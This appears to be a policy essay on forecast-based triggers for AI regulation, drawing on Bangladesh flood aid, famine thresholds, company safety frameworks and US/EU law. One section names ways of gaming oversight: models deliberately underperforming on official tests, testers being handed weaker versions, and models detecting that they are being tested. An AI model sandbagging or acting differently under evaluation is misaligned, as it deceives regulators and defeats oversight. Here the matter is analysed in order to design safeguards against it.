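The Jamuna River in Bangladesh floods severely about once every five years, and aid used to arrive long after the water did. In June 2020, UN agencies and their partners agreed on a plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), with a trigger in two stages:

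- Readiness: ten days ahead, a forecast gives more than a 50 per cent chance that the river's flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. Agencies then receive money to prepare.
- Activation: five days ahead, Bangladesh's flood centre predicts that the water will pass a mark 85 centimetres above the official danger level. Agencies then deliver the aid.

The plan also specified the aid in advance. For example, poor households would get 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone, and farmers would get animal feed and flood-proof storage. A UN emergency fund set aside $5.34 million, and the UN's relief chief approved the plan on 26 June, so nobody had to debate the spending once the forecasts came in.

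The river reached the readiness trigger on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. Within five days the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had paid almost 23,000 households, though it had planned to reach 55,500. The money came 100 days earlier than in the 2019 floods, as WFP's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* reports.

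*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* reports that households that received the cash were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating than comparable households that did not, and 12 per cent more likely to evacuate. This is good evidence that the payments helped, but weaker evidence that paying early is better than paying late, because it compares cash with no cash. The evaluators, writing for the Center for Global Development, conclude that speed is crucial.

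The agencies knew they would sometimes pay families when no flood followed. When they checked the five-day forecast against past floods at one station, it had predicted 67 per cent of them, and 29 per cent of its alarms were false. If the activation trigger did equally well, 71 of every 100 payments would arrive before a real flood, so the agencies would spend about $75 for each $53 payment that did. That is a low price, especially since a poor family can also use the money when no flood comes.

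The readiness trigger was much less reliable. In a reconstruction of the years since 1987, it went off five times, but activation followed only twice. Three other activations came without a readiness alarm. The agencies could tolerate these errors because a false readiness alarm wasted only some preparation, and a missed one lost them only five days' notice.

A trigger for AI would rely on a much shorter record than the decades of river records that flood forecasters had to test their models against. Companies would also have reasons to fight it, whereas nobody loses out when a flood forecast triggers a cash payment to a family.

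### A threshold that obliges nobody

The system that the UN and its partners use to classify famine sets a threshold but doesn't oblige any government or agency to act when it is met. An area is in famine when at least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day. In a district of 500,000 people, that death rate means at least 100 deaths a day.

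In Somalia, analysts began warning of a crisis in 2010, and the UN declared famine in July 2011. Donors gave much more after the declaration, but researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people had died between October 2010 and April 2012, many of them before the declaration. The threshold for declaring famine was based on deaths that had already happened, and each donor could still decide whether to pay once it was met.

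### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposes triggers for AI. An if-then commitment requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

His main example is a model that can talk someone through making a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that the commitment might apply once someone with a college education, no special expertise, about $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10 per cent chance of making one with the model's help. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users could not get this help and that terrorists could not steal the model.

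Nobody can run that experiment, so developers would use easier tests, such as questions about laboratory problems. A model that fails these tests is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest the ability is near.

Such a commitment, like the blueprint that seventeen researchers proposed in 2024, can win over people who disagree about the danger, because those who doubt the danger expect the commitment to require little more than testing. But Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that regulators would eventually have to enforce them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued during the dispute over SB 1047 that governments should make companies write and keep such commitments, but that it was too early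 to put specific thresholds into law.

### What happened to the companies' own triggers

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, let the company keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, not "critical". In 2025 the company simplified the framework to two thresholds, High and Critical, and moved the risk of AI persuasion outside it, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities.

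OpenAI's framework classes a model as Critical for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out for a coming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also planned to revise the framework. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

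The threshold led OpenAI to take expensive precautions, but the company chose many of them after it saw the test results. The framework therefore served more as a warning than as a trigger for precautions set in advance.

Anthropic's 2023 policy went further and committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were not ready in time. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace of development.

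In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it into very costly safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would break, but they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

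One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was in its ninth version by July 2026, applies when the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, doubling the rate would make them improve 81-fold, because two years of progress would fit into one.

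This led to a dispute that a regulator should expect too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that is a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one, and no current measurement could reliably detect the difference. METR thought Anthropic might have met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published enough of the underlying forecasts.

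*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Nine months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause. A company can be more or less cautious than its policy requires, so outsiders can't rely on a trigger the company sets for itself to predict what it will do.

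Thresholds can also look wrong once a model crosses them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 would probably have required a pause if AI showed signs of deception, that models have since shown such signs, and that companies should therefore pause. But people knew much less about AI in 2020 and might have set some thresholds too low. Lawmakers need a way to correct bad thresholds without letting companies drop inconvenient ones.

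In the *California Report*, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to choose each threshold to suit the policy's goal, and to be able to change both the metric and the cutoff. For example, Newsom criticised training cost as a measure of danger, but it can still show which companies can afford paperwork. The advice is sound, but a regulator that can change a threshold at any time isn't bound by it. One solution is to allow changes only at a scheduled yearly review, and never while a decision under the old threshold is pending.

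### An invented example: AI-enabled cyberattacks

Suppose a government fears a cyberattack that is carried out mostly by AI agents and causes at least $10 billion of damage in its country. It estimates the average loss from such an attack at $20 billion. It plans three steps, each adding to the one before, and uses the action threshold formula, *C*/(*eL*), to decide when each step is worth its cost.

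| | 1. Reporting | 2. Outside testing | 3. Limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost a year | $10 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of expected loss prevented | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Probability that starts it | 2.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Measured indicator | A model completes half the tasks in a standard hacking test | A model breaks into a simulated company network without help | A model exploits unknown flaws in 3 of 10 well-protected systems |
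| Forecast question | Chance of such an attack within 12 months, without a reporting duty | The same, without outside testing | The same, without a limit |
| Panel's answer | Higher of two medians | Average of two medians | Lower of two medians |
| Measure | Developers report serious incidents, including escapes during tests, within 72 hours | Approved outsiders test each such model for 30 days before release | Only vetted users, such as security teams, may use the model |
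| Expiry | 2 years | 1 year | 90 days |
| Condition for relaxing it early | Forecast below 1.5% for a year | Forecast below 7% for six months | Forecast below 20%, or testers can't get past the safeguards |

Two panels of 15 people, one of security specialists and one of forecasters with good records, answer the questions every three months. Stricter measures require more agreement between the panels. Suppose the specialists' median is 40 per cent and the forecasters' is 14. Step one uses the higher figure, 40, and step two uses the average, 27, and both pass their thresholds. Step three uses the lower figure, 14, which is below its threshold, so the limit does not start.

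Step one, the reporting duty, starts if either the indicator or the forecast reaches its threshold, while the other two steps need both. Suppose each signal gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time and misses 20 per cent of real dangers, independently of the other. Acting on either signal then gives a false alarm 36 per cent of the time and misses 4 per cent of real dangers, and requiring both swaps these two rates. A needless reporting duty is a small burden, so a high rate of false alarms is acceptable for step one, as it was for the readiness stage in Bangladesh.

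The organisers have to ask each question on the assumption that the step is not in force. Otherwise, the forecast could stop the step from starting when it is needed. Suppose the chance of an attack is 36 per cent without the limit and 27 per cent with it. If the organisers asked only how likely an attack was, forecasters who expected the limit to start would answer 27 per cent. That is below the 30 per cent trigger, so the limit would not start, and the country would face a 36 per cent chance of an attack.

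The thresholds for relaxing a step are lower than those for starting it, because otherwise a forecast hovering around 30 per cent could switch the limit on and off every few months. On its expiry date, the step lapses unless the panels and tests justify it again. The limit resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period, but it applies only when the forecast and the model's test results justify it.

The regulator also has to run the tests often. OpenAI's models scored 27 per cent on one hacking exercise in August 2025 and 76 per cent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A regulator that tested yearly could have learned most of a year late that a model had passed 50 per cent.

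### How companies and officials could cheat

A developer could train a model to do badly on the official test, or give the testers a weaker version. The regulator can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret, testing the exact model the company plans to release, and having skilled people try to get the best performance out of it. The penalty for deception should also hurt the company more than the limit would. Nobody can rule out cheating completely, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

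Incident reports are even easier to manipulate, because a company can leave things out. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people comply even with some mandatory reporting rules, such as those on reactions to vaccines, and they note that American air safety investigators offer limited immunity to encourage voluntary reports. For this reason, a company doesn't trigger any of the steps above just by honestly reporting many incidents, though the panels do consider its reports.

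Officials can cheat too, by choosing estimates that produce the threshold they want. An official who favours the limit could lower the threshold for step three from 30 to 15 per cent by putting the average loss at $40 billion instead of $20 billion. An opponent could raise it to 60 per cent by putting the loss at $10 billion. The government should therefore publish its estimates and fix the thresholds before it sees any forecasts. It can also check whether the choice of estimate would change the decision. If the panels agree on 8 per cent, the reporting duty is worth its cost under all three estimates of the loss, and the limit isn't worth its cost under any of them.

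### Disputes over what happened

After a large attack, people will argue about whether AI did most of the work and whether the damage reached $10 billion. The dispute over the cost of cleaning up MTBE suggests the amount of damage may be as hard to settle as AI's role. The rule should name a small group of investigators to decide both questions within, say, 60 days.

These disputes would do limited harm, because the measures start on a forecast and not on the attack itself. A wrong decision about a past attack would make the forecasters' scores less accurate, but it wouldn't start or stop a limit. A dispute over an indicator is more serious, because a model could go on sale while testers argue over whether it exploited two systems or three. The rule could count an unclear result as meeting the indicator when deciding whether to require more testing, which is cheap, but require a second test,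 within two weeks, before limiting release.

### What American and European law would require

No general rule in the United States forbids an agency from relying on a forecast. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency usually has to propose a rule, show the public its main evidence and respond to comments. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must explain how its evidence led to its choice. The same month, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, it let stand the nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would never leak, and told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

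An agency would have to publish the forecast questions, the answers and the panel's reasons, and explain why it trusts forecasters who have often been wrong about AI. Publishing only the median forecast would probably not be enough. The agency should also put the thresholds through public comment, or a court could object, as the Fifth Circuit did to the FDA's unwritten rule on e-cigarettes.

Congress would have to authorise this kind of trigger clearly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The agency must also make the final decision itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the communications regulator to set charges using a private company's financial projections because the company only advised and the regulator decided. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires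 panels that advise the government to be fairly balanced and work in public. Public meetings would make it harder to collect private forecasts before any discussion, so Congress might need to create an exception.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court applied the precautionary principle to a ban based on a possible future harm. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because bacteria might become resistant to it. The court held that regulators need not wait for proof, but they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk and must first have scientists assess the risk as thoroughly as they can. It upheld the ban, even though the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate danger. A forecast backed by tests of existing AI models should meet this standard, but a panel's guess about an ability that no model has shown might not.

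EU measures must also be proportionate, and regulators are expected to review precautionary ones as evidence improves, so a rule with expiry dates would fit well. Like American law, EU law limits how much discretion officials may hand to an outside body. The AI Act already contains a simple trigger, under which a general-purpose model is presumed to need the strictest duties once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that number and add other indicators, much as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

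### Slow courts

The lawsuit over the EPA's limits on leaded gasoline took more than two years, so a 90-day limit would expire long before a similar case ended. If a judge suspended the limit during the lawsuit, it would protect nobody. Otherwise, a company could lose months of sales without ever getting a hearing. Anthropic lost sales for almost three weeks without a hearing when the government restricted Fable 5.

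Lawmakers can require opponents to bring most legal challenges before a trigger goes off. The Clean Air Act generally gives opponents 60 days to challenge a rule after it is published, and a law on AI triggers could do the same. Courts would then review the thresholds, the panels and the measures before any of them took effect. When a trigger went off, the company could still dispute whether its model had met the indicator, but a court could decide that narrow question in a few weeks.

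### Should elected officials decide instead?

A trigger would leave policy decisions with elected legislators, because the forecasting panels would only supply a probability. Legislators would decide how much a cyberattack matters compared with delayed products when they set the thresholds, and they could repeal the law at any time. The UN's relief chief likewise made the real decision about Bangladesh in June, before anyone knew whether there would be a flood.

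The stronger objection is that legislators can't foresee the circumstances in which a trigger will go off. The limit on release might start during a wave of attacks, when hospitals and small firms need the same model to find flaws in their own systems. An official who sees this should be able to stop the limit from taking effect.

The law could therefore let a minister cancel a step within ten days by publishing the reasons. The companies would lobby the minister, who might give in. But the minister would have to explain the decision, unlike a government that does nothing when the UN declares a famine. The override makes most sense for the limit on release, where a mistake in either direction can do a lot of harm. Reporting and testing are so much less of a burden that they can start automatically.
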